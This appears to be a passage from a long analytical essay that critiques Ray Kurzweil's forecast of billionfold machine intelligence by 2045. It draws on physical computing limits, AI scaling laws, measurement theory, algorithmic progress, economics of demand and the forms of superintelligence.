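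Reversible computing hardware is at an early stage. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built small reversible processors in the 1990s, and Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that reversible logic had shown the expected savings. In 2012 physicists in Lyon confirmed Landauer's limit by slowly erasing a single bit, stored in the position of a microscopic bead, and measuring the heat. Vaire Computing, a start-up, has made a test chip that returns some of its switching energy to the power supply. But the AI chips that companies buy in quantity are all conventional, and reversible chips would have to replace them on a vast scale within two decades for the 2045 figure to be achievable.

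### Ceilings and what could be built

Kurzweil also gives much higher figures for what physics allows. Seth Lloyd, a professor at MIT, calculated the maximum speed of a one-kilogram computer that converts all its mass into energy. This is about four times the energy divided by Planck's constant (Kurzweil uses π instead of four, which makes little difference). A kilogram contains 9 × 10^16 joules, so the limit is about 5 × 10^50 operations per second. Kurzweil concedes that such a computer would be in much the same state as a thermonuclear explosion and would need "some careful packaging, to say the least".

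His lower ceiling, 10^42 cps per kilogram, is for a computer that stays cool. He bases it on the rock described earlier, whose atoms hold at least 10^27 bits, each changing about 10^15 times a second. He infers that a rock organised for a purpose could compute at that rate without needing energy. This is a big inference because a computer has to correct errors, which don't arise when atoms just jostle at random.

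If the ceiling is right, a tenth of a milligram of matter could do 10^35 cps, so the laws of physics don't rule out the billionfold figure. Kurzweil can fairly use this against people who say exponential growth must soon hit a physical limit. But it isn't evidence that machines will reach the figure by 2045. A B300 does about 5 × 10^15 operations per second and would need to be about 26 orders of magnitude faster to approach 10^42. Kurzweil doesn't expect $1,000 to buy 10^42 cps until 2080.

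Eric Drexler's design for a mechanical nanocomputer is a better guide to what Kurzweil had in mind for the 2040s. Its trillion processors would calculate by sliding rods and then returning them to their starting positions, which makes the design reversible. Kurzweil estimates that a cubic centimetre of it would reach 10^21 cps. Nobody has yet built a cubic centimetre of such machinery, whose parts would be a few atoms wide, but at that density $1,000 would have to buy 100 litres of it, and the world would have to make a tenth of a cubic kilometre every year.

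## Does more computation mean proportionally more intelligence?

Even if manufacturers could build and power 10^35 cps of new machines in a single year, Kurzweil's billionfold advantage would be in computing capacity, not necessarily in intelligence. He assumes that intelligence rises in proportion to capacity, but nobody has shown this. The best evidence, from training AI models of many sizes, suggests that ability rises much more slowly than the computing that goes into it.

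### The missing step

In chapter 3, Kurzweil moves from computing to intelligence in one clause. After projecting the price of computing in the mid-2040s, he continues, "so the intelligence created per year" will be about a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence. Everything before "so" concerns computing. In later statements he leaves out computing altogether. For example, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his forecast that people will multiply "our effective intelligence a billion fold" by 2045.

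Immediately after setting the date, Kurzweil asks what share of an object's computation is useful. He says that if two methods give the same result, the less efficient one should get credit only for the amount of computation that the more efficient one needs. For example, a program that sorts a million names by comparing every pair makes about 500 billion comparisons, while a good sorting program makes about 20 million. By Kurzweil's rule, the first program gets credit for only about 20 million. He uses this rule to compare a brain with a stone, but he should also have applied it to the machines of 2045. Their 10^35 cps would count in full only if no other method could give the same results with less computation.

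The quantity of thinking can grow in proportion to computation, since twice as many machines can run twice as many copies of a program and finish twice as many separate jobs. This leaves open whether the thinking gets any better, as well as the separate question of whether many copies add up to one larger intelligence.

### Where the software was to come from

Kurzweil accepts that hardware alone will not produce a mind. AI Impacts quotes him as saying that understanding "the software of intelligence" is even more critical, and he expected that understanding to come from brain research. He argued that the resolution of brain scanners and the databases of scans and models were doubling every year, and that models would keep pace with the data because researchers quickly turned new data into working models. He expected scientists to reverse-engineer the brain by about 2030, a forecast that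 *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) discusses.

AI Impacts objects that he never measures this progress in years or compares it with hardware progress, so we cannot tell from his argument whether the software would arrive in time. The step from data to understanding is also weak, because researchers may learn very little from the extra detail that a scanner with twice the resolution provides. Biologists, for example, had a full map of the roundworm's neural connections for decades and still had no lifelike simulation of it.

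Kurzweil also tried to estimate an upper limit on how complicated the software could be. Gizmodo's *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain* describes his reasoning. He argues that the human genome contains the brain's design. Its three billion base pairs hold six billion bits, or about 800 million bytes. Much of the genome repeats itself, so it compresses to about 50 million bytes. He assigns half of that to the brain, or 25 million bytes, which he equates to about a million lines of code.

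The biologist PZ Myers replied that the premise is false. In his view, the genome holds a collection of molecular tools and rules for switching them on, and a brain takes shape as cells use those tools in response to one another. One commenter on *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* offers a sensible compromise, treating DNA as a program written in a very complicated language, the human body, with a person's life as its input. Kurzweil may then be right that the brain has a short description, as long as there is also a body to interpret it and experience to serve as input. But as another commenter notes, a short description does not make the program easy to write, and it does not show how much computing the program needs.

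### Allen and Greaves

In their October 2011 *Technology Review* essay *The Singularity Isn't Near*, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves criticized Kurzweil's forecast. In an extract in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), they argue that running today's software faster is not enough, because someone also has to write smarter software.

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* describes three ways that Allen and Greaves thought programmers might get human-level software: understanding the brain in scientific detail, duplicating a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. They thought all three were unlikely by 2045, mainly because of what they called the complexity brake. According to the extracts in *Existential risk from AI*, they held that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more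 complicated their theories become. They also held that breakthroughs come irregularly and often force researchers to revise what they thought they had settled. They expected the brain to be an especially hard case. In a passage that *The Complexity Brake* reproduces, they write that evolution has shaped every structure in the brain to do a particular thing, whereas a computer has billions of identical transistors.

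Cannon (2011) argued in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that duplicating the brain could get round the complexity brake, because scanning lets people simulate systems they do not understand. Allen and Greaves had anticipated this. A scan shows how the parts connect, but a modeller also has to know how each part behaves, and they thought that knowledge was growing slowly too. The roundworm is evidence for their view that a scan is not enough.

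Kurzweil (2011) replied to Allen a week later in *Kurzweil Responds*, complaining that Allen seemed not to have read the 2005 book, since the essay cited only Kurzweil's 2001 article. He said he had written the book to answer objections to his earlier work, including the charge that software is "stuck in the mud" (*Kurzweil Responds*, 2011). He had already disputed that charge in Edge's *One Half an Argument*, where he recalled that a $5,000 speech recogniser in 1985 knew 1,000 words, could not follow continuous speech and took three hours to train. Far better software, he said, cost $50 by then.

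Kurzweil's best example in his 2011 reply came from the mathematician Martin Grötschel, who studied a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and methods of 1988. By 2003 it took about a minute, a speedup of roughly 43 million. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. The example shows that software can improve, but it is a weaker answer to Allen and Greaves. They were saying that nobody could state the problem of human cognition precisely enough to write a program for it, whereas the planning problem had an exact mathematical statement from the start.

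AI Impacts thought that Allen's essay gave too little support to settle whether the Singularity will arrive by 2045. It might arrive by then even if progress is slow and has a long way to go, and finding out would require measured rates of progress in neuroscience and AI. The same criticism applies to Kurzweil, because his measured rates are for scanners.

### McDermott and self-improvement

The computer scientist Drew McDermott reviewed the book's case for AI in *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI* (2006). According to Goertzel's *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007), McDermott criticized, among other things, the idea that a program could reach the Singularity by repeatedly improving itself.

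A program could keep improving itself forever and still gain only a limited amount. Suppose a program makes itself 10 per cent better, the improved version finds a further 5 per cent, and each later version finds half as much as the one before. Together, these improvements leave the program only about 21 per cent better than when it started. The outcome depends, as with Kurzweil's equations for hardware, on how quickly improvements become harder to find, and he has no estimate of this for software.

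Goertzel, an AI researcher, found McDermott's arguments against self-improvement unconvincing. He thought Kurzweil had described one plausible future very well, in which human-level AI is first achieved by emulating the human brain. He also described another possible future, in which the first human-level systems would not resemble people and would learn by acting in virtual worlds.

### What trained networks changed

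The software that came closest to Kurzweil's forecast was made by training large artificial neural networks on text, not by scanning brains. Such a network is a program with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It predicts the next word throughout an enormous amount of text, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce its errors. Further training rewards it for useful answers. Nobody writes the rules that the finished network follows, and its makers can explain only some of them. These networks now hold conversations, write software and do advanced mathematics.

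Engineers have created very capable software with hardly any "scientifically deep understanding of cognition", which weakens Allen and Greaves's central premise that nobody could create the software for the Singularity without it. They built it from scratch, a route Allen and Greaves had considered and dismissed, and found that a fairly simple method improves steadily with more data and computation. Cannon's claim that the Singularity does not require understanding looks better than it did in 2011, although he had brain scanning in mind.

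Kurzweil expected human-level software around 2030 and was far closer than most of his critics, but he was wrong to expect it to come from neuroscience. The design of neural networks owes something to early ideas about neurons, but little else to neuroscience. The review *Runaway Artificial Intelligence?* called Kurzweil too conservative on this point and predicted synthetic AI well before anyone could scan a brain neuron by neuron.

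The success of these networks also helps the billionfold claim in one respect. Training runs now show that more computation, used in the same kind of training, reliably gives a better model. This refutes an objection a critic could make in 2005, that no amount of hardware would make a computer cleverer. Proportionality is a much stronger claim, though, and the same runs let us measure how much better the model gets.

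### A scale with a zero

To say that one thing is a billion times another, we need a scale with a true zero and meaningful ratios. Length is measured on such a scale, since zero metres means no length and six metres is twice three metres whatever units we use. Zero on the Celsius scale is the freezing point of water, so a day at 20 °C is not twice as hot as a day at 10 °C. On the Kelvin scale, which starts at a true zero, it is only 3.5 per cent hotter. In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens gave the name "ratio scales" to scales like length and "interval scales" to scales like Celsius.

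IQ is at best an interval scale, so someone with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone with 70, and a score of zero would not mean no intelligence. Test designers compare each person's results with the rest of the population's and assign scores so that the average is 100 and about two-thirds of people fall between 85 and 115. The highest scorer among ten billion people would have an IQ of about 195, and a machine that outperformed that person would have nobody left to be ranked against. Pinker, in *Comments on General, Artificial, and Super-Intelligence*, defends IQ as a measure of how people differ but calls it "completely irrelevant" to AI. He describes it as a statistical construct, with no theoretical foundation, that covers only the narrow range where people fall.

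Kurzweil still makes ratio claims about intelligence, as when he describes future scientists who are a million times more intelligent than today's. Such a claim has no clear meaning until someone specifies what quantity is a million times larger.

Intelligence may not be a single quantity that can be multiplied. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom as saying that bats interpret sonar better than people do and that calculators beat us at arithmetic. A phone multiplies numbers well over a billion times as fast as a person with a pencil. Machines gained that billionfold advantage in arithmetic long ago, and it transformed much less than Kurzweil expects of 2045. Any single ratio of machine to human intelligence would depend on how much weight arithmetic gets against abilities such as running a hospital.

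Calculations per second (cps) form a ratio scale, which is probably why the billionfold figure sounds so exact. But cps measures what goes into thinking, as litres of petrol measure what goes into a journey. We can work out the distance from the litres only if we know how much petrol the car uses per kilometre and that amount stays the same throughout.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by Kwa, West and colleagues at the non-profit METR, tests AI models on tasks that skilled people have also done against the clock. It defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate, and finds that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace it would grow a billionfold in a little over seventeen years. But a billion times a one-hour horizon is 114,000 years, and nobody can time a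 person on a task of that length. Hours have a true zero, so a two-hour horizon is twice a one-hour horizon, but it doesn't mean twice the intelligence, since people who can do a two-hour job can often do a four-hour one by carrying on. The horizon also depends on the choice of tasks, mostly software work, and on the success rate. Requiring success four times in five shortens it severalfold.

Benchmark scores have a natural zero, but they also have a ceiling, so a model that already gets 1 per cent right can improve its score at most a hundredfold. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index avoids the ceiling by combining many tests with a statistical model in which the chance of a right answer depends on the gap between the AI model's ability and the question's difficulty. Adding 50 to every ability and every difficulty would change no prediction, so the index has no natural zero. It can show that one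 lead is twice as large as another, but not that one model is twice as able as another. Chess ratings work in a similar way. A lead of 400 points means expected odds of ten to one, so a lead of 3,600 points would mean odds of a billion to one. That would be a valid billionfold ratio, but it would compare odds at chess, not intelligence.

| Measure | Does it have a true zero? | What a billionfold increase would mean |
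|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second | Yes | A billion times the calculations, of whatever use |
| IQ | No | Nothing |
| Time horizon | Yes | From one hour of human work to 114,000 years |
| Percentage of answers correct | Yes | Impossible for any model that scores more than a ten-millionth of a per cent |
| Capabilities index or chess rating | No | Nothing for the score itself, though one can compare odds |

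### What nine orders of magnitude buys

Even without a scale for intelligence, researchers can study how a measure of performance changes as they add computation. They have done this most carefully for a language model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word). The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

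Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss falls as a power of the computation spent on training, with an exponent of about −0.05:

L ∝ C^(−0.05).

Each tenfold increase in computation, C, multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. A billionfold increase multiplies it by 10^(−0.45), or about 0.35, so by this measure improvement is not proportional to computation. The law held over many orders of magnitude, which is why companies felt able to spend so much on larger models.

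This can't continue for ever, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula with a floor:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 411.7/D^0.28.

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and training takes about C = 6ND operations. The floor of 1.69 represents the part of the text that no model of this kind could predict. With the combination of N and D that minimizes the loss for each C, the loss above the floor shrinks as C^(−0.15).

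DeepMind's own model, Chinchilla, took about 6 × 10^23 operations to train. The best loss the formula allows for that much computation is 1.93. With a billion times as much, it is 1.70. In terms of probability, the typical chance that the model gives to the right next token rises from 14.5 to 18.3 per cent, and the floor corresponds to 18.5 per cent. The larger model would need about 86,000 times as much text, or 2.6 × 10^17 tokens, which is around 24 million words for every person alive. Nobody should trust a fitted curve nine orders of magnitude beyond its data. (Researchers at Epoch AI later refitted the same experiments and put the floor at about 1.82, so even that number is uncertain.)

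This improvement is a 12 per cent reduction in loss. It also brings the model 24 times closer to perfect prediction, because the part of the loss above the floor falls from 0.24 to 0.01. Neither figure measures intelligence, and neither is anywhere near a billion.

Small changes in loss can matter a lot, though. A system that makes a mistake in one step out of a hundred finishes a hundred-step job without error 37 per cent of the time. If it makes a mistake in one step out of a thousand, it succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and it can manage jobs ten times as long with the same success rate as before. If errors per step fell in proportion to the loss above the floor, a billionfold increase in computation would lengthen the jobs by a factor of 24, so a model that could manage an hour's work could then manage a day's.

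Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in his blog post *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. On this rule, each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence, so a billionfold increase adds nine times that amount. Outside estimates suggest that GPT-4 took roughly 70 times as much computation to train as GPT-3. A billionfold increase equals about five successive increases of that size, although GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3 also came partly from better data and methods.

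We can't use Altman's rule to calculate how many times more intelligent one model is than another, because the answer depends on the unit we use to count computation. The base-10 logarithm of 10^25 operations is 25, and a billion times more operations gives 34, an increase of 36 per cent. If we count in billions of operations, the same two runs score 16 and 25, an increase of 56 per cent. The ratio of two temperatures changes in the same way when we convert them from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Altman is summarising a trend and should not be read as defining a quantity.

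Altman adds that the value to society of each further step in intelligence rises faster than exponentially. If so, this could offset the logarithmic relation between computation and intelligence, and a billion times the computation might be worth a billion times as much or more. This is the best defence of Kurzweil's proportionality, but it concerns economic value rather than intelligence, and Altman offers it as an observation without measurements to support it.

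Companies have since found other ways to use computation. In 2024 OpenAI introduced models that work through a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and published charts of their scores on a mathematics competition. The scores rose roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of computation, both for the training that taught the models to reason and for the time they took on each answer, so each further gain of the same size required multiplying the computation again. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, compared the two lines in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) and estimated that it took about 10,000 times as much of this training to match the gain from 100 times as much answering time.

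The economist John Quiggin suggested in *Singularity draft review* (2005), a post about Kurzweil's book on the blog Crooked Timber, that most problems may eventually come to resemble weather forecasting, where steady improvement needs exponential growth in computation. He called such problems "polynomial" but accepted a reader's correction that they are exponential. In a polynomial problem the work grows as a fixed power of the size, such as n², while in an exponential problem each extra unit of size multiplies the work.

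| Work needed for a problem of size n | What a billion times the computation buys |
|---|---|
| Proportional to n | A problem a billion times larger |
| Proportional to n² | About 32,000 times larger |
| Proportional to n³ | 1,000 times larger |
| Proportional to n⁴ | About 178 times larger |
| Proportional to 2^n | 30 units larger |

In terms of resolution, a weather model belongs in the fourth row. Halving the distance between grid points in all three dimensions gives eight times as many points, and the time steps usually have to be halved too, so the work increases sixteenfold. A billionfold increase in computation therefore allows seven or eight halvings. But small errors in the starting conditions grow exponentially, so each halving extends a useful forecast by a roughly fixed amount of time. Forecasting further ahead therefore behaves like the last row. Intelligence would grow in proportion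 to computation, as Kurzweil claims, if every problem it has to solve belonged in the first row.

### Better algorithms

Kurzweil can reply that his figure leaves out improvements in software. A method that reaches the same result with half the calculations has the same effect as doubling the hardware. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), Epoch AI researchers found that the computation language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

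If algorithms halved the required computation every eight months, they alone would provide a billionfold gain in twenty years. At the sixteen-month doubling time in Kurzweil's 2024 book, a trillion dollars' worth of machines in 2045 falls short of the billionfold ratio by a factor of about eight million, which algorithms improving at that rate would make up in about fifteen years. This is the strongest reason to think that 2045 could look more like Kurzweil's forecast than chip prices suggest.

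A study of where past gains came from makes the extrapolation look less safe. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an estimate that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations of those years from small models, one at a time, and measured the loss in efficiency. These experiments, together with published estimates for other innovations, accounted for a factor of less than 100. Most of the rest came from replacing the LSTM, an older kind of network, with the transformer, the design behind current language models. The transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run, from modest for small models to enormous for large ones.

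If that is right, much of the eight-month figure reflects one very good idea, whose benefits grew as companies spent more on computing. There may be others like it, but nobody can predict when they will come, so the figure does not show that algorithms will keep improving at the same rate until 2045. Progress in algorithms and progress in hardware also partly overlap, so multiplying the two trends may count some of the gain twice.

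Returns diminish even with better algorithms. A more efficient algorithm has the same effect as extra chips, and each further tenfold gain in efficiency improves performance by about the same amount.

### Falling prices and demand

Quiggin assessed the value of extra computation without measuring intelligence, by asking what people would do with it as it became cheaper. He sketched the idea in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005) and set it out a week later in the review. If computing power doubles every two years, it grows a thousandfold in twenty. People might use it to do mostly the same things as before, very fast and at almost no cost, in which case computing's contribution to economic growth would fade away. Or digital technology might take over more and more of the economy, as it had already taken over photography and music, and each sector it reached would start to improve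 at the pace of computing. Quiggin's example was communications, where productivity had grown by 4 or 5 per cent a year for decades before jumping to about 70 per cent a year around 1990. He wrote that a few years of such growth across the whole economy would make most current economic calculations irrelevant.

Economists can tell the two cases apart by the elasticity of demand for computation, ε, which compares the growth in the quantity people buy with the fall in price. If people buy Q = kP^(−ε) at price P, they spend PQ = kP^(1−ε). As the price falls, spending therefore rises if ε is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. If the price falls a thousandfold, spending halves with ε = 0.9, doubles with ε = 1.1, and rises a thousandfold with ε = 2. Quiggin concluded that economic growth could continue at its usual 3 per cent or so only if ε stayed very close to 1, which he called a knife-edge.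 In 2005 he thought the true value was a little above 1. He found Kurzweil unconvincing but would not rule out very rapid growth, and he thought even a small chance of it was worth planning for.

Kurzweil's own figures put ε almost exactly at the threshold of 1. He has the price of computing falling a billionfold between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s, while the world keeps spending a trillion dollars a year. On Quiggin's reasoning, if people spend the same amount as before after such a fall in price, they are finding uses for the extra computing just fast enough to keep the economy on its ordinary path. If intelligence grew in proportion to computing, people could buy a billion times as much of it for the same money, and one would expect them to spend a great deal more.

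Recent spending looks quite different. By Epoch AI's figures, purchases of AI chips rose about fifteenfold between early 2023 and late 2025, while a dollar came to buy about three times as much computing. Buyers therefore acquired about 45 times as much, which implies an ε of roughly 3.5. The true elasticity is probably lower, because some of the increase came from models becoming more useful and from companies buying in the hope of future income. Still, the growth in purchases suggests that people have not yet run short of uses for computation, and it supports Kurzweil's forecast more than his own assumption of constant spending does.

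The parts of a job that computers can't speed up limit how much faster the whole job can go. A commenter on the review of Kurzweil's book cites Amdahl's law, a rule about computer programs that applies equally to an economy or a research project. If computers speed up 90 per cent of a job and the other 10 per cent takes as long as before, the whole job can never go more than ten times faster, even with a billion times the computing. For a billionfold speedup, machines would have to take over all but a billionth of the work. A drug company might design a new medicine in an afternoon and then wait years for the results of a clinical trial.

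## Can human intelligence be added up and compared with a machine total?

To calculate his ratio, Kurzweil estimates all human intelligence by adding up the computing capacity of individual brains. That total is different from what humanity can do.

Some human abilities add up across people, and others don't. Ten people who can each carry 20 kilograms can carry 200 between them, but ten people who can each clear a high-jump bar at 1.5 metres can't clear one at 15. Some mental work, such as marking exam papers, is like carrying, and some, such as finding a proof that no one has managed to find, is more like jumping. Ten billion people can mark far more papers than ten million can, but it isn't obvious how much better they are at finding the proof.

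### Capacity, effort and achievement

"All human intelligence" could mean at least three things. Total capacity is the computing capacity of every human brain added together, which Kurzweil puts at 10^26 calculations per second. Applied capacity is the part of that total that people are using on a particular problem. Joint ability is what people can achieve together using language, written records, institutions and the division of labour.

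The capacity people apply to any one problem is usually a tiny share of the human total. Suppose 10,000 researchers work on a problem for 40 of the week's 168 hours. At 10^16 cps each, they apply about 2.4 × 10^19 cps on average, a four-millionth of the human total. AI chips with that peak speed cost about $130 million at the average price of late 2025. If Kurzweil's brain figure is right, and if someone has software as good as the researchers, which is very doubtful, machines could outweigh all the human effort in an important field long before they approached 10^26 cps, so his threshold is far too high for judging when that would happen.

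Joint ability is harder to measure. If ten billion people with brains like ours each lived alone on an island, with enough food but no way to send a message, Kurzweil's sum for them would be 10^26 cps, the same as for a civilisation of ten billion that builds airliners and makes vaccines. But each islander would have to work out everything from the beginning and could not pass on any discoveries.

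Kurzweil's own estimate of memory helps explain the difference. He puts an expert's knowledge at 100,000 "chunks" in one field and 10^7 in all. If the ten billion islanders all learn much the same things about fishing and shelter, together they know little more than 10^7 different chunks. A civilisation with 10,000 specialisms has 10^9 chunks of expert knowledge alone, a hundred times what one person can hold. Its members have no more cps or memory than the islanders, but they have learned different things and can ask each other.

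People's joint ability can therefore grow while their brains stay the same, as it did with the printing press, which didn't increase anyone's calculations per second. Some of civilisation's knowledge is now on both the human and machine sides of Kurzweil's comparison, because today's language models learned from text that enormous numbers of people wrote.

### Would equal capacity favour the machines?

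Kurzweil expects machines with the same capacity as people to outperform them because machines share skills, remember exactly and work without stopping, but he does not quantify these advantages.

The advantage of constant use is the easiest to estimate. Someone who works 40 hours a week for 46 weeks works 21 per cent of the hours in a year, and about half the world's people have jobs, so roughly a tenth of all brain-hours go into paid work. On that count, machines that never stop do about ten times as much work as people with the same total cps. This probably overstates the machines' advantage, since people also think outside paid work and their brains stay active during sleep.

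Shared skills could be worth much more. Each surgeon has to train for more than ten years, but anyone with a working program can copy it in minutes. Copying would remove most of the cost of education, which is one of the main limits on the number of experts.

AI Impacts answers that having some advantages doesn't show that machines are better overall. A 2005 chess program, for example, had an exact memory and never tired, and anyone could copy it, but it couldn't plan a dinner party. Kurzweil would reply that he is talking about machines that also have human powers of pattern recognition. This makes his argument much stronger, but it assumes that the machines already match people at what people do best. His list also leaves out whatever people still do better, so it can't show whether machines are ahead overall.

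Copying also has a drawback, because copies share their mistakes. Suppose 101 people each have a 60 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent. The majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If 101 identical programs, each with the same 60 per cent chance, all give the same answer, the majority is right no more often than one program alone. Engineers can vary the copies, for example by training them on different material, but then they no longer all have the same skills.

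On the other hand, copies might find it easier to trust each other. Carl Shulman argues that emulations (software copies of human brains) made from one saved version would start with the same motives, which their makers could test thoroughly beforehand. If the copies also agreed to be deleted after a limited time, before their values drifted apart, they could cooperate even without laws to enforce their promises. Such a group could avoid much of the effort that human institutions put into contracts, audits and supervision. This depends on the original having good motives, since every copy would share any bad ones.

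### What 10^35 cps could be

Suppose that manufacturers do produce 10^35 cps in a year, and that 10^16 cps is enough to run a mind as able as a person's. We still don't know what the machines would be like. Nick Bostrom, co-author of the roadmap on whole brain emulation, distinguishes three forms of superintelligence in his 2014 book of that name. *Superintelligence 5*, a post written for an online reading group on the book, summarises them:

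- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. Adding members improves it, and so does organising them better.
- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice can't do at all, much as people can do things that other animals can't.

The post compares them to three ways of being a better baker: baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. A total in cps covers speed and quantity. Even for the collective form, Bostrom requires the whole group to perform vastly better than any existing system across many very general fields, so a large number of minds is not enough by itself.

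The table divides 10^35 cps among minds that run at different speeds. The row for 10,000 times human speed uses an estimate from *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book about the dangers of superhuman AI. The page assumes that a machine needs a thousand sequential steps to reproduce the effect of a single nerve impulse. Transistors switch so quickly that the machine would still think 10,000 times faster than a person. The estimate leaves out the time a real machine needs to fetch data from memory, which is often slower than the steps themselves.

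| Speed compared with a person | cps for each mind | Number of minds | Years of human thinking each mind does in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 10^16 | 10^19 | 1 |
| 100 times | 10^18 | 10^17 | 100 |
| 10,000 times | 10^20 | 10^15 | 10,000 |
| 1 million times | 10^22 | 10^13 | 1 million |

The top row has a billion machine minds for each of Kurzweil's ten billion people. Every row totals 10^19 years of human thinking per calendar year. Kurzweil estimates all human thought over the last ten thousand years by assuming ten billion brains throughout, which gives 10^14 years of thinking. (This overestimates the total, since the world had fewer than a billion people until about 1800.) His machines would do that much thinking in a little over five minutes.

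The table can't be extended to a single human-like mind using all 10^35 cps, because that mind would have to run 10^19 times faster than a person. The five milliseconds that a neural connection needs to reset would shrink to 5 × 10^-22 seconds. Light travels about a thousandth of the width of an atom in that time, so no signal could get from one part of the mind to another fast enough. A single mind with this much computing would have to be bigger than ours, not just faster, with a great many parts working at once. How much better it would think depends on the returns to computation within a single system.

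Vinge's question about a very fast dog can also be asked about a very large number of dogs. A dog has about two billion neurons against Kurzweil's hundred billion for a person, so on his scale it has about 2 × 10^14 cps. Five hundred billion dogs would then equal the human race. Nobody would expect them to invent calculus, however much time and organisation they had.

A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out the steps of any computer program, so one could argue that differences in the quality of intelligence are only differences in speed. In practice, though, there are things that people can't do. At one calculation a second, a person would need about 300 million years to work through a single second of a mind that runs at 10^16 cps, and need not understand the thoughts the calculations produce.

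Bostrom thinks the form of superintelligence matters less in the long run, since any of the three (a faster mind, a large group of minds, or a better kind of mind) could eventually build the others. But that would take time, and a total of 10^35 cps is not enough to estimate how long.

### Many hands

Extra copies of a mind and extra speed help with different tasks. In an example from *Superintelligence 5*, someone who works ten times as fast finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at normal speed find it only a little sooner. The post suggests that a fast mind can do anything a comparable group can, at least as well, because a group has to divide up the work and communicate. Groups have more varied knowledge, but a fast mind could try different approaches one after another.

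We can put numbers on this with Amdahl's law. Let s be the share of a job in which each step has to wait for the one before. N copies then finish the job

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

times as fast as one mind alone. If s is 1 per cent, even 10^19 copies finish no more than 100 times sooner. Minds that run 10,000 times as fast speed up the sequential steps as well, so 10^15 of them could finish a million times sooner, as long as nothing in the job has to wait for the outside world.

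Communication delays would matter more to minds that think faster. Light needs about 0.07 seconds to travel halfway round the Earth, a delay people hardly notice in conversation. To a mind running at 10,000 times human speed, it would feel like about 11 minutes, and a reply would take as long again. A team of such minds would have to stay close together or communicate mostly as people do by letter.

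Members of a large group have trouble keeping up with each other's work, however fast they are. If each of 10^19 copies wrote one page a day and read a thousand, each would read only one of every 10^16 pages written. They would need the equivalent of editors, managers and departments, which can be slow. As the post observes, companies and governments take far longer to respond than the people in them do.

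They would also repeat each other's work. Suppose there are M promising approaches to a problem and each of n researchers picks one at random. The expected number of different approaches that somebody tries is

M × (1 − (1 − 1/M)^n).

If researchers each pick one of 1,000 approaches at random, 100 researchers cover about 95 approaches and 1,000 researchers cover about 632. Ten thousand cover nearly all of them, so the last tenfold increase in researchers adds less than 60 per cent. With good coordination, 1,000 researchers could cover them all, but then there would be nothing left to try until someone thought of a new approach. A billion times as many researchers would help only if they were also better at thinking of new approaches, or if the supply of approaches were enormous.

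Readers of *Superintelligence 5* argued about whether something like this has already happened in science. One commenter counted advances on four lists of significant discoveries and found that the number per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists probably grew by about as much, so total output stayed roughly flat. He blamed organisation, arguing that scientists can read only so many papers, so most new work goes unnoticed however good it is.

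Others thought that earlier scientists had found the easy things first. A researcher who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, wrote that the first experiments were simple enough for many laboratories to do. Within a few years, a publishable result required stacking several ultra-thin sheets without a flaw. He also asked whether anyone would expect a scientific establishment the size of the one in the 1700s to match today's rate of progress, and it is hard to answer yes.

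None of this is strong evidence, because the counts were unpublished when he posted them and a list of "significant" advances may include roughly the same number from each period whatever scientists achieve. The disagreement still matters for Kurzweil's claim, since machines that share memories and skills could do far better than the same number of people if poor organisation is holding science back. If the remaining problems are just harder, a billion times as many minds would run into the same difficulties as ours, only much sooner.

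### Altman and Musk

Sam Altman of OpenAI made a forecast resembling Kurzweil's at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026. He said that, if OpenAI was right, by the end of 2028 data centres could hold "more of the world's intellectual capacity" than exists outside them. *Sam Altman says not even the CEO’s job is safe from AI* (Angelo, 2026) reported the remark in Fortune, and Hindustan Times' *Couple of years away from superintelligence* quotes almost the same words. Altman called it an extraordinary statement and said he could be wrong.

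He did not define intellectual capacity. Forbes India's *Data centres to hold more intellectual capacity than humans by 2028* took him to be comparing data centres with human minds. He probably meant that, but "outside" could also include every laptop and phone. According to Hindustan Times, he told reporters after the speech that an OpenAI model had solved seven of ten research-level mathematics problems at an event called First Proof, and that some models had produced new results in theoretical physics. These results are signs of quality, but they don't measure how much capacity data centres hold or show how to measure the capacity outside them.

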